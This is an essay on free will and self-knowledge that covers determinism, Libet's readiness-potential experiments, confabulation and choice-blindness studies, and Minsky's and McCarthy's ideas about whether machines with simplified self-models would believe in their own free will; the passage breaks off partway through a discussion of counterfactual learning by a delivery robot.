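# Would intelligent machines have an illusion of free will, and could they judge themselves better than people do?

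## What free will is, and where people misjudge their own choices

Free will is the capacity to choose between courses of action in a way that is up to the chooser. Most people believe they have it, and philosophers usually consider it necessary for moral responsibility. Programs now make choices too, and some can answer questions about them. This raises the question of whether an intelligent machine would also believe it has free will, whether that belief would be mistaken, and whether the machine might know its own choices better than people know theirs.

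A driver reaches a fork where the river road and the motorway both lead home, and she takes the river road. A navigation program with the same map and traffic reports picks the river road for another car. Someone then asks both whether they could have picked the motorway. The driver says of course she could have, because she thought about it for a moment. The program, if it is designed to answer, might print that the motorway was on its list and scored two minutes worse. Both answers sound sensible, but they may not answer the same question, and the driver's may not be the better informed.

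The philosophical dispute about such answers usually starts from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including our choices. If determinism is true, the state of the world an hour before the fork, together with the laws, settled that the driver would take the river road. Incompatibilism is the view that she did not choose freely if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) explains that an incompatibilist who learned that determinism was true would conclude that nobody has ever had free will. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known argument for incompatibilism in 1975. He argued that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so what follows from them, including a turn at a fork, is not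 up to us either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) discusses the view that a choice can be free even if the past and the laws of nature fixed it. A compatibilist can accept all of the physics and still say that the driver could have taken the motorway, meaning roughly that she would have gone that way if she had preferred it, or if the radio had reported an accident by the river, and that nothing stood in her path. A statement about what would have happened if something had been different is called a counterfactual. Much of the disagreement between compatibilists and incompatibilists is about whether such counterfactuals are enough for freedom. Incompatibilists think freedom also requires that the driver could have turned the other way with everything, including her own wishes, exactly as it was.

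Discussions of free will often fail to distinguish a process, an experience and a judgement. The process of choosing is what happens in a brain or a computer when it compares options and settles on one. The sense of choice is the experience, while deciding, that several options are open and that the choice is up to oneself. Belief in free will is the judgement that one could have done otherwise. The driver presumably has all three. The navigation program goes through a process of choosing, and a designer could make it print "I could have picked the motorway", but that output would not be evidence that the program experienced anything.

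### Two ways of being wrong about a choice

If the sense of choice, or the belief in free will, is an illusion, people could be making either of two errors. The first is believing that a choice had no sufficient cause, meaning that nothing already in place guaranteed it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky traced this missing-cause error to the simplified picture that people have of their own minds. The second is the wrong-cause error, which is being mistaken about what the cause was. For example, a driver says that she took the river road for the view, when in fact she was following the lorry in front.

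She could make either mistake without the other. A determinist can overlook the lorry, and someone who thinks her choices are uncaused may still accurately list the considerations that swayed her. Believing that a choice had no sufficient cause is a mistake only if it did have one, and no psychological experiment has established that human choices in general do. Mistakes about which causes moved someone are much easier to detect, because an experimenter can secretly control one of the causes and then ask people what moved them.

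A compatibilist may hold that ordinary people do not believe in uncaused choices. On this view, the driver's "I could have" never denied that her choice had causes, so determinism cannot make it false. Philosophers mostly used to settle what ordinary people believe by consulting their own intuitions. Nahmias, in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, describes the common claim that ordinary people see an obvious conflict between determinism and free will, which leaves compatibilists with the burden of explaining the intuition away. In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues tested the matter by surveying people's judgements before philosophy had influenced them. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), the same four philosophers reported results that count against that claim. Cova and Kitano reviewed the literature in *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility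 of Free Will and Determinism* and concluded, with some reservations, that most people seem to have compatibilist intuitions.

That conclusion is uncertain. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* acknowledges some data on both sides, and cites a 2015 survey by Deery, Davis and Carey in which participants leaned towards compatibilism on some items and incompatibilism on others. It also presents two preregistered studies of how people misunderstand determinism. Some think it means that their thoughts and wishes make no difference to what they do. Others confuse it with fatalism, the view that the outcome will happen whatever anyone tries. Others assume that some chance remains in a scenario that rules it out. Someone who denies free will in a deterministic world because she thinks wishes would have no effect there is not really an incompatibilist, and someone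 who affirms it because she has assumed some chance is not a compatibilist. The ordinary belief in free will probably doesn't include a settled view on whether determinism rules it out. If so, it would be a mistake to interpret "I could have done otherwise", from a person or a machine, as a denial that the choice had a sufficient cause.

### The moment of deciding

The most famous experiment in this area studied how people choose when to bend a finger. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) had students watch a spot of light circle a dial on a screen once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the students could flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand at any time, and in most sessions they were told to let the urge come by itself, without planning. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.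 Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical shift that builds up before self-paced movements. The readiness potential is only readable in an average over many movements, so Libet and colleagues averaged over series of 40, and got usable data from five people.

On average, the students placed their wish to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In the series where they reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before muscle activity, or some 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. In series where some of the acts involved planning, it began about 800 milliseconds before the wish. The students' reports were not perfectly accurate. When the researchers delivered a faint pulse to the hand at random moments, the students placed it about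 50 milliseconds too early on average. They also reported moving some 85 milliseconds before there was any appreciable muscle activity. But these errors are too small to close the gap between the brain signal and the wish, and correcting for the 50 milliseconds mostly widens it.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can initiate a freely voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. If they are right, a person who thinks her conscious decision started the movement has the order of events wrong, which is a wrong-cause error. The finding does not establish a missing-cause error, because brain activity half a second before a movement is not evidence that the past as a whole guaranteed the movement, and Libet did not treat it as such. Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, held that a person can still consciously veto the act before the movement, and that free will is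 therefore not excluded. One can also doubt how much we can learn about choosing a road from a finger movement, because the students had no reason to prefer one moment to another, whereas a driver may consciously weigh the options for quite some time.

A more serious problem is how to interpret the signal, known as the readiness potential. Libet took its onset to be the start of the process that produces the act. The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed instead that a level of activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and the finger moves when that level happens to cross a threshold. The general instruction to move sooner or later pushes the activity weakly upward, but it decays without further input. Averaging the activity before 40 movements, aligned at the moment of crossing, produces a gradual climb, because the drift is slow and every stretch was chosen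 for ending in a movement, and so at the threshold. The curve looks like a process that began half a second or more before the movement, although nothing in particular need have begun then on any single trial. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, cautiously suggests that the readiness potential may reflect random fluctuations that stay below the threshold until one of them reaches it.

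The model also makes a new prediction, and *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a test of it. People pressed a button whenever they chose, but occasionally a sound came at an unpredictable moment and they had to press at once. If the background level drifts, responses should be fastest when it happens to be near the threshold as the sound comes. A slow shift like the readiness potential should then precede the fast responses, beginning well before the sound, even though the person was not preparing to move. The recordings showed this pattern. If the model is right, the decision comes much later than Libet supposed, and close to the time at which people say they decided. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts it roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. This would remove most of Libet's evidence that awareness lags behind the decision. Not everyone accepts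 the model, and *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the meaning of the signal as contested.

Even if Schurger is right, a smaller wrong-cause error remains. A chance drift is part of why the finger moved at this moment and not a second later, and a person who explains the timing by her wish alone leaves it out. Calling the drift "random" does not imply that it has no cause. Noise in a model is whatever the modeller does not track, and the model fits the recordings equally well whether or not each fluctuation in the brain has a sufficient cause.

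### The feeling of having done it

Libet's students moved their own fingers, but Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, asked whether a person could feel that she had intended something somebody else did. Their theory is that the feeling of willing an act is an inference. People have this feeling when they think of the act shortly beforehand, the thought matches the act, and there is no other obvious cause.

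To test the part about timing, they seated each of 51 students opposite an assistant who posed as another student. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 little toys, stopping every half minute or so. After each stop the student marked on a line how much she had intended it, and the researchers later converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. She also heard words over headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction. On four trials the assistant had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as the swan, and the student heard "swan" 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

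On average, the students rated these forced stops as 52 per cent intended, compared with 56 per cent for the stops that the assistant had left entirely to them. As the theory predicts, they rated the forced stops higher when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Hearing a toy named did not seem to influence where the students stopped, since on the free trials they did not stop significantly closer to a toy they had just heard named.

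This evidence is suggestive but thin. The assistant could not always force the stop, so there are only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students gave ratings for all four timings. The 56 per cent figure for free stops is also oddly low if the scale measures a plain sense of "I did that". More likely, the students were rating their share in a movement that two people made with their hands on the same board, in which case claiming only part of it would not be much of a mistake.

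The experiment supports Wegner and Wheatley better when considered alongside others they cite, some of which show people making the opposite mistake. In one by Wegner and Fuller, students answered easy questions by pressing "yes" and "no" keys on behalf of an assistant, whose fingers lay on top of theirs. The students thought the assistant was hearing the same questions, but the assistant heard nothing. The students got 87 per cent of the answers right, so the answers were plainly their own, yet they credited the assistant with 37 per cent of the influence. When Brasil-Neto and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the motor area on one side of people's brains, people tended to move the finger on the opposite side while still feeling that they chose freely which finger to move, though the researchers did not report in detail how they assessed that feeling.

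So people can feel that they chose an act when its cause lies partly elsewhere, and feel little or no sense of choice when the act is entirely their own. These are wrong-cause errors, about who or what produced an act. According to Nahmias (2005), Wegner concluded more broadly from such findings that our experience of mental causation comes from an unconscious inferential mechanism. Even if it does, the inference could still be right most of the time, and Wegner and Wheatley grant that the apparent and real causes of action probably agree in some proportion of cases. The experiments did not measure that proportion in everyday life. They also did not test for missing causes, since a person who correctly feels that her intention moved her hand learns nothing from that feeling about what caused the intention.

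### Reasons given afterwards

If people infer their own part in an act, they may also infer their reasons for it. Introspection here means reporting one's internal states by a process that depends on those states, rather than by guessing from outside evidence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people's explanations of their own judgements and choices come not from introspection but from general ideas about what makes people do things, and that these explanations are right when those ideas happen to fit.

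In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was of the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs meant to steer their later answers. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked for their reasons, students said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

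People also claimed influences that were not there. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted an effect very close to the one the readers claimed. This seems the most telling result in the paper, because students who had not read the description gave much the same answer as those who had, as one would expect if neither group was drawing on experience.

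Psychologists call a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour confabulation, and it is a clear example of a wrong-cause error. It is unclear how common confabulation is. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, although they add that their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. They concede that another influence may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated, so a person who named it was right, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs made the intended answer more common in the group, but about one student in ten would have given it anyway, and for that student "my mother uses it" may be true.

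Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when individuals misjudge their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) as they happened, and no more than 26 per cent even when detections revealed in later interviews were included. The similarity of the two faces made no difference, but people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose.

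Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature found only in the face they had not chosen, such as dark hair when they had pointed at the blonde. Dark hair cannot have drawn them to the blonde, so we can tell without group statistics that these individual explanations are false. Other explanations fitted only the face originally chosen, so the real preference sometimes came through.

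Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. They have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them, and the choice mattered little. They raise the possibility that people who get the right photograph back confabulate too, because their explanations were so hard to tell apart from those of people given the wrong one. But they present this as the radical reading, and it does not follow from the result. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) later produced something like the reverse effect, in which people rejected, with very high confidence, an outcome they wanted because they had reached it by the wrong movement. Perhaps people in such tasks largely keep track of where they moved their hand.

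### Predicting, explaining and judging oneself

Self-evaluation covers three abilities, and a person or a machine could be good at one and poor at another.

Predictions about one's own choices are the easiest self-judgments to score, because they can be compared with what one later does. The psychologists Latané and Darley found that the more bystanders there are, the less likely people are to help a stranger in distress. Nisbett and Wilson report that when Latané and Darley described their experiments to others, those people predicted that the presence of bystanders would not affect their own behavior.

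An explanation of a choice is harder to check because, if true, it implies something about what the person would have done in different circumstances. If the driver took the river road for the view, she should have been less inclined to take it on a foggy day, other things equal. We can test the explanation by changing the alleged cause and seeing whether the choice changes, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they left the crib out of the story.

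The remaining ability is judging one's own competence and correctness. Its measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. People are often overconfident about their own performance. In the choice-blindness study, for example, Johansson and colleagues described a hypothetical experiment with swapped photographs to the participants who had not noticed any swaps, and 84 per cent of them said they would have noticed.

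The navigation program from the fork in the road might be good at some of these kinds of self-judgment and bad at others. It could predict its own route without error by running the same calculation twice on the same data, yet misidentify the traffic report that decided its choice and have no information about how often its estimated arrival times are right.

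## Minsky's machine with a simplified model of itself

The navigation program's account of its own choice depends on the information it holds about itself. The same is true of the driver, and Minsky used this in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) to explain why people believe in free will. He had been revising the five-page paper since about 1954 and did not regard it as finished, but published it when more revision "seemed unfruitful". In *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, he describes it as a theory of self-knowledge and the illusion of free will. He ends the paper by predicting that intelligent machines will be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are.

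Minsky wanted to explain the belief that some choices come from a will that follows no rules and yet isn't random. This is more specific than "I could have done otherwise". It is close to the belief behind the missing-cause error, but it also rules out luck.

### What a model is

Most people can predict, without trying it, what would happen if someone pushed a jug off a table. Minsky inferred that something inside them must stand in for the jug and the table, and he called this a model. By his definition, A* is a model of A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. A street map is a good model of a town for a driver but a poor one for a plumber looking for the water mains. Minsky thought that definitions that leave out the observer end up circular or rely on vague talk about "essential features".

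In *The Self*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) compared self-models to the different ways of thinking about a car that won't start. You need to think about mechanical parts if the key is stuck, circuits if there is no spark, and fuel if the tank is empty. He argued that people likewise switch between many models of themselves, each useful for some questions and giving wrong answers to others. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a self-model is accurate without saying which questions it is for. He also thought that people often have better models of their friends than of themselves.

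In the 1965 paper, Minsky was careful not to claim that a model occupies a separate region of a brain or program. People use knowledge to interpret a question as well as to answer it, so there may be no clear boundary between the model and the machinery that uses it.

### Answering questions about oneself

Minsky wrote M for a man, W for the world, and W* for the man's model of the world. Since the man is part of the world, W* includes a model of him, M*. He uses M* to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is. But to answer a very broad question, such as what kind of thing he is, he needs M**, a model that describes M* in general terms.

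Minsky first used this scheme to explain why people think of mind and body as separate. He thought that our world models have roughly two parts, one for physical matters such as weight and shape, and another for goals, meanings and social life. The self-model is divided the same way, with one part for the body and another for thoughts and wishes. When someone asks a man about his nature, he describes this division in his self-model by saying that he has a body and a mind, and he believes he is reporting a fact about what he is made of.

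The scheme is only a sketch. Minsky could not say how a person tells which questions need the higher-level models. He also admitted that the models are not simply nested, because a higher-level model must be able to run a lower-level one, as a program runs a subroutine. But his argument about free will depends mainly on the claim that people answer general questions about their minds by describing a simplified model of the mind.

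Minsky did not expect scientific progress to change these models much. Chemists still use the concepts of chemistry, although quantum theory underlies them, because quantum theory is too remote from most practical problems. He thought that people would keep a separate psychological model of themselves for similar reasons, even if neuroscience and artificial intelligence succeeded completely. If so, a person or a machine could learn that its choices are determined and still describe them as before.

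### Why the will stays empty

Someone who tries to describe how her mind works will notice some areas where she knows the rules, or thinks she does. The driver at the fork might know that she gets impatient when she is hungry and avoids the motorway after dark. In other areas she knows no rules. She could suppose that chance decides there, but Minsky thought people find this as humiliating as being run by rules, since either way something else is in control. So they add a third part to the model and call it the will, the spirit or the conscious agent.

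Minsky's most original claim is that this third part must stay empty. Suppose the driver notices that she takes the river road whenever she has had a bad day at work. She moves this regularity to the part of the model that contains rules, and now says it's just a habit. She will do the same with any other pattern she finds in her choices, so the will never acquires any content. She can say only that it accounts for whatever she hasn't explained yet.

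This explains why people have so little to say about how the will works, but it doesn't show that free will doesn't exist. An incompatibilist who believes in free will could reply that she never expected the will to follow regularities, so a model that stores only regularities would leave it out even if it existed. To call the belief an illusion, Minsky needs a separate argument that free will doesn't exist, and he gave one in *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*. According to the scientific view, he wrote, everything that happens depends on deterministic laws or on chance, and chance gives no real freedom, because it merely adds "a capricious master" to the lawful one. His theory of self-models adds nothing to this argument, which is standard in the free will debate, but it does explain why people would believe in a third alternative even if there isn't one.

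The number of people who believe in it is uncertain. The surveys by Nahmias and his colleagues suggest that many people's idea of free will doesn't require uncaused choices. Minsky's account would not apply to someone who means only that she would have taken the motorway if she had preferred to.

### A delivery robot at a junction

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building and comes to a junction where both corridors lead to the right desk. Its planning program estimates how long each corridor will take, using crowding figures learned from hundreds of earlier trips, and picks the quicker one. The self-model it uses to answer questions is much smaller. It contains the destination, the battery level, a list of closed corridors, and a rule that the robot must go past the charging point on the left whenever its battery is below 20 per cent.

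On Monday the battery is at 15 per cent and the robot turns left. If someone asks why, it can find the rule in its self-model and answer that it needed to charge. If they ask whether it could have turned right, it can say no, not with the battery so low.

On Tuesday the battery is full. The planner estimates 41 seconds for the left corridor and 43 for the right, so the robot turns left again. Its self-model doesn't record those estimates and shows only two open corridors, with no rule favouring either. When someone asks why it turned left, the robot can report only that it chose to. When they ask whether it could have turned right, it says yes, because nothing in the self-model ruled that out.

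If the program is deterministic, its software, data and sensor readings determined the turn on both Monday and Tuesday. The robot gives different answers because its self-model includes the cause of Monday's turn but not of Tuesday's. Minsky made this point at the end of his paper, where he wrote that we can learn only about a man's or a machine's self-model from the strength of his or its conviction about such matters.

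Tuesday's "yes" may still be true in the compatibilist sense, since the robot would have turned right if the left corridor had usually been more crowded. It is false only if it means that the robot could have turned right with its program, its data and the corridors exactly as they were. Some compatibilists would call both turns free, because the robot's own processing produced them and nobody pushed it. A critic can reply that the processing came from the programmers and the data of earlier trips, neither of which the robot chose.

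Suppose an engineer adds the planner's estimates to the self-model. The robot can then explain Tuesday's turn by saying that the left corridor was two seconds quicker, so the turn moves from the unexplained part of the model to the part with rules. If asked why it expected the right corridor to take 43 seconds, the robot may still be unable to explain.

A self-model that covered only the robot's body could help it predict whether it would fit through a door, but it couldn't help with any of these questions because it would contain nothing about how the robot decides. Minsky thought that intelligent machines would need to model their decisions too, because a machine that solves hard problems has to represent its own goals and resources in order to break the problems into parts and divide its effort between them. In his 1982 magazine article *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he added that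 a robot should not begin a long project unless it knows enough about itself to be fairly sure that it will stay "interested" until the end. But a robot can know its goals, abilities and persistence without knowing why it prefers one corridor by two seconds, so the self-knowledge that Minsky expected to be useful would still leave gaps like Tuesday's.

### The childhood conjecture

The robot on Tuesday could have said that it didn't know why it turned left, or that the turn was probably random, instead of saying that it chose. Opacity, the lack of access to the processes that produce one's choices, explains why the self-model has a gap, but not why anyone would fill it with the idea of a will.

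Minsky conjectured that the explanation lies in childhood. Children learn to recognise when others are forcing them to do something, and they learn to dislike it, whether they resist or give in. When somebody later tells them that laws of nature "control" their behaviour, they mistakenly treat this as another case of compulsion and resent it. Resisting the laws of nature is futile, but the resentment persists, and people justify it with bad explanations because the alternative is emotionally unacceptable.

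Minsky called this a conjecture and cited no studies of children or adults to support it. It is somewhat plausible, because people often talk about determinism as if it were coercion. It could also explain why many people find the topic upsetting rather than just puzzling. It is less convincing about chance. A coin toss doesn't force anyone to do anything, so it is unclear why disliking compulsion would stop someone from accepting that some of her choices are random. The conjecture also seems to predict that people who had more controlling parents, or who hate taking orders, will believe in free will more strongly. This could be tested, but Minsky didn't propose a way to do so.

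In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky later gave other reasons why people might want to believe in a will that do not depend on childhood. He argued that the belief has social advantages, because it supports a sense of personal responsibility and the moral codes that keep order in a group. He also argued that it helps people be content with their limited ability to predict themselves. These explanations are compatible with the childhood one, and he offered no evidence of how much each contributes.

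If people believe in a will partly because they hate being controlled, a machine that nobody bullied might have the same gap in its self-model but have no motive to fill it. The delivery robot could simply report that its self-model doesn't cover the cause of the turn. Minsky predicted that machines would be confused and stubborn. His theory gives a reason to expect confusion in any machine with a simplified self-model, but stubbornness seems to need a motive, and the only motives he described come from human childhood and society. A machine might acquire one of them if it had to live among people who hold one another responsible, or if its designers gave it a dislike of outside control. Otherwise, his prediction of stubbornness is not well supported.

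### Choices that seem free

The 1965 paper explains a general belief about the mind. In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky proposed that a particular decision seems free when it depends on low-level processes that the higher levels of the mind know nothing about.

Minsky's example is a choice between two homes, one with a mountain view and one closer to work. There is no natural way to compare a view with a short drive. One process in the mind might imagine living with the view and react to it, another might imagine the long drive, and a third might compare the two reactions. If the comparison produces a compelling reason, the person can say what decided the choice and doesn't regard it as especially free.

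Sometimes no compelling reason turns up. The mind then brings in more and more low-level processes, and the parts that produce speech get almost no information about these except that they are taking time. The comparison could go on forever, but the mind has other tasks, and eventually another part of it stops the comparison. Minsky concluded that freedom of will has less to do with how we think than "with how we stop thinking". The person gets whichever home was ahead when the comparison stopped, and since she can't explain the outcome, she says "I decided to".

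This goes further than the 1965 account because it distinguishes choices that should seem free from those that should not. It fits trivial choices quite well. On Schurger's model, for example, drifting brain activity settled when Libet's students moved, and they were unaware of it. It fits important choices less well, since someone who makes a great sacrifice to keep a promise can usually say exactly why she did it, and may well think of it as one of the freest things she has ever done. Minsky could answer that she is using "free" in another sense, to mean that the choice expressed her values. But then opacity explains only one of the things people mean by calling a choice free.

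Opacity can't be enough to make a choice seem free either, as some of Minsky's own examples show. Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, pointed out that people can't explain how they get their ideas. They say "it occurred to me" or "it came to me". The process behind a new idea is as hidden as the process behind choosing a home, yet people describe the idea as something that happened to them. Presumably this is because the home buyer had two options in mind before she settled on one, whereas nobody considers an idea before having it. So for a choice to seem free, the chooser probably must also represent several options as open to her.

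The navigation program at the fork had a list of options, but if its designers also gave it a full record of the scores, there would be no gap in its account of how it chose. The delivery robot on Tuesday had both a list of options and such a gap, so it is more likely to form the belief that Minsky described.

### Could a machine understand itself too well?

Two claims in Minsky's paper seem to conflict with his expectation that intelligent machines would be as confused as people. He wrote that a person who thoroughly understands a machine or a program feels no urge to attribute volition to it, and that a machine can contain a complete model of itself. Together, these claims seem to imply that a machine could understand itself thoroughly and so should not attribute volition to itself.

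The claim about complete self-models is correct. Minsky noted that one can construct a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, that prints out its entire description and can also carry out any other computation. A full self-description therefore doesn't require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Such a machine can use its description to work out what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

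A machine can't analyse everything it is doing while it is doing it, because each step of the analysis would be a new step to analyse, and it would never get past the first. Minsky thought a machine could still understand its basic principles of operation and, with enough memory, examine a recorded past state in full detail.

The tension becomes much weaker once we distinguish having a description from understanding it. A complete copy of the delivery robot's program and data would include every crowding figure, but neither the robot nor anyone else could tell from millions of numbers why it turned left. The robot would need a summary, which would leave things out. In the 1982 article, Minsky made the same point about building self-aware machines. He thought that giving a machine its inner information would be easier than giving it enough common sense to use that information.

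In the 1984 afterword, Minsky applied this to people. He argued that a clear view of all the connections between our nerve cells would be useless to us, since scientists have looked at those connections through microscopes for years without finding a comprehensive theory of what they do. He also considered what would happen if we could hear the signals in our spinal cord as we walk. Biofeedback devices make some bodily signals audible or visible, and people who use them may learn to control an injured limb more quickly, but they don't learn how the circuits work. Researchers who study walking had recorded such signals for decades, and according to Minsky they made progress only by applying existing theories of mechanics and control engineering.

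So a machine could have complete access to itself and still find its choices hard to explain. But Minsky wrote in 1982 that, although people are poor at explaining themselves, he saw no reason in principle why we couldn't make machines that are much better than we are at finding out about themselves. We could give them better ways of watching their own mechanisms at work. He thought machines might in principle even be capable of "more and better consciousness" than people have, by which he meant self-awareness. He was less sure that building them would be wise. He also acknowledged that no interesting machine can in general predict exactly what it will do, because it would have to compute faster than it can. Lloyd's proof, two sections later, is about this limit.

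Minsky's explanation of why people have so little insight into themselves may not apply to machines. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, a 1998 interview, he suggested that evolution had good reasons not to give us accurate insight. Our most powerful ways of solving problems take many steps in sequence, and if each step had required an accurate picture of the mind's own workings, our ancestors would have thought too slowly to survive. A machine that consulted a detailed self-model at every step would also be slow, but an engineer can let it act first and consult its records later. Those records can be much better than human memory. Minsky once described human consciousness as depending on parts of the brain that remember a little of what other parts did in the last two or three minutes, while the delivery robot could keep an exact log of every junction for years.

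This suggests that a machine's belief in its own free will might depend on when someone asks. While the robot is still comparing corridors, it may have no way of knowing which one it will take, so both are open in its self-model. An hour later, it can look up the two estimates and explain its choice correctly. People often don't know what they will choose beforehand or why they chose it afterwards, and they sometimes make up a reason, as in the choice-blindness experiments. A machine with good logs could explain its past choices correctly and still be uncertain about a choice while making it.

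I think the most reasonable interpretation of Minsky's prediction is therefore a conditional one.

A machine will share people's confusion about free will if its self-model is as simplified as theirs and it has no better source of information when asked about its choices. Designers could deliberately cause this confusion by hiding the planner from the self-model, or prevent much of it by keeping good records and building programs that can interpret them.

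A machine with a poor self-model might not realise how poor it is. In the 1982 article, Minsky claimed that people build "a network of half-true theories" about themselves, which gives them the illusion that they can see into their own working minds. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger later built a theory of the self around the similar idea that people do not recognise their self-model as a model. If the robot's self-model included a note that it omits the planner's estimates, the robot could answer on Tuesday that something outside its self-model had decided the turn. Without the note, it would probably conclude that the turn had no cause, because its self-model recorded none.

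### Does the illusion require experience?

An obvious objection is that the robot's answer is only a report. When the driver says that she could have taken the motorway, she presumably remembers what it was like to hesitate between the roads, but the robot might print the same sentence without having experienced anything. Minsky's theory explains why a system would say, and perhaps believe, that it has free will. It doesn't explain why deciding should feel like anything, so it doesn't obviously account for the sense of choice.

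Some researchers doubt that a better program would close this gap. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for it. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible as artificial intelligence becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, the delivery robot could have a false belief about its will, in whatever sense a robot has beliefs, but it would not feel that it was choosing.

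Minsky would have rejected the contrast. In the 1998 interview he called the idea of a separate world of subjective experience "just an excuse" for our lack of good theories of how brains work. This is close to what philosophers call illusionism, the view that the brain's simplified model of itself produces our conviction that we have a special inner experience beyond what the brain does. An illusionist would say that the driver's sense of choice also consists in how her brain represents her options and her part in choosing between them. On this view, a robot would have the same sense of choice if it represented itself in the same way and the representation played the same role in its memory, reports and later decisions.

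In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1997), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best reason to think robots might one day be conscious is that people are conscious and are "a sort of robot" themselves. This shows at most that some physical mechanisms are conscious. Dennett's examples of the mechanisms in living things include digestion, metabolism and self-repair, which a delivery robot lacks and which someone with Seth's view might consider essential to consciousness. That person could agree with Dennett that people are mechanisms and still disagree with him about whether a program with the right self-model would be conscious.

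Illusionism is also harder to defend about experience than about the will. Someone can accept that she has no uncaused will and conclude that she was wrong about how she makes choices. It is less clear what it would mean for her to be wrong that she felt torn at the fork, since seeming to feel torn is arguably a way of feeling torn. An illusionist has to explain that seeming without relying on experience, and an empty slot in a self-model doesn't explain it on its own.

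People's own testimony will not settle the dispute. In the 1984 afterword, Minsky imagined someone protesting that she certainly doesn't feel like a machine. He replied that if she isn't a machine, she is in no position to say how it feels to be one. If she is, she still can't assume that she would know it, just as she can't learn how an engine works by driving a car. The same reply applies to a robot that insists that it has feelings, or that it doesn't. Its self-model could produce either answer, depending on its design or training, so we would have to examine how the robot works to find out whether the answer was right.

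## McCarthy's robot that can but won't

Minsky treated belief in free will as a mistake that machines might share with people. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought a useful robot would have to regard itself as having choices. He also thought the robot could be right about this even if it were entirely deterministic.

In July 1988, McCarthy told the members of an electronic mailing list that most of their discussion of free will was too vague to be useful. AIList Digest (1988) records that he suggested a narrower problem, which was how a deterministic robot should reason about its own free will, in both its past and its future choices. He asked whether the robot could do better next time by reasoning that it could have acted differently and that the outcome would have been better. If not, he asked, would robots always be worse than people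 at learning from experience?

Barry Kort replied that the interesting case is a robot whose knowledge gives it no reason to prefer one option over another, like the fabled donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. He thought it would have to pick at random, so a deterministic robot would decide to become non-deterministic. David West replied that a robot that picks the action with the highest estimated benefit has no use for the freedom to pick a worse one. If the result is bad, the robot should use that new information to revise its estimates. West added that if such a robot thought about its situation, it would presumably feel no obstacle to doing the obviously correct thing and conclude that it had free will.

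A fixed rule such as "if neither pile is better, take the one on the right" would save Kort's donkey without randomness. Randomness is more useful against an opponent who might predict the choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. West's answer is closer to what McCarthy asked for, but it doesn't cover how the robot should reason about the option it didn't take.

### Learning from what did not happen

Suppose the delivery robot turns left on Wednesday and gets stuck behind a trolley for a minute and a half. It can raise its crowding figure for the left corridor without considering the right one. But if it also saw through a glass door that the right corridor was empty, it could learn more by working out that it would have arrived early had it turned right. A robot that reasoned "my program determined the turn, so turning right was never possible" would not consider what would have happened if it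 had turned right.

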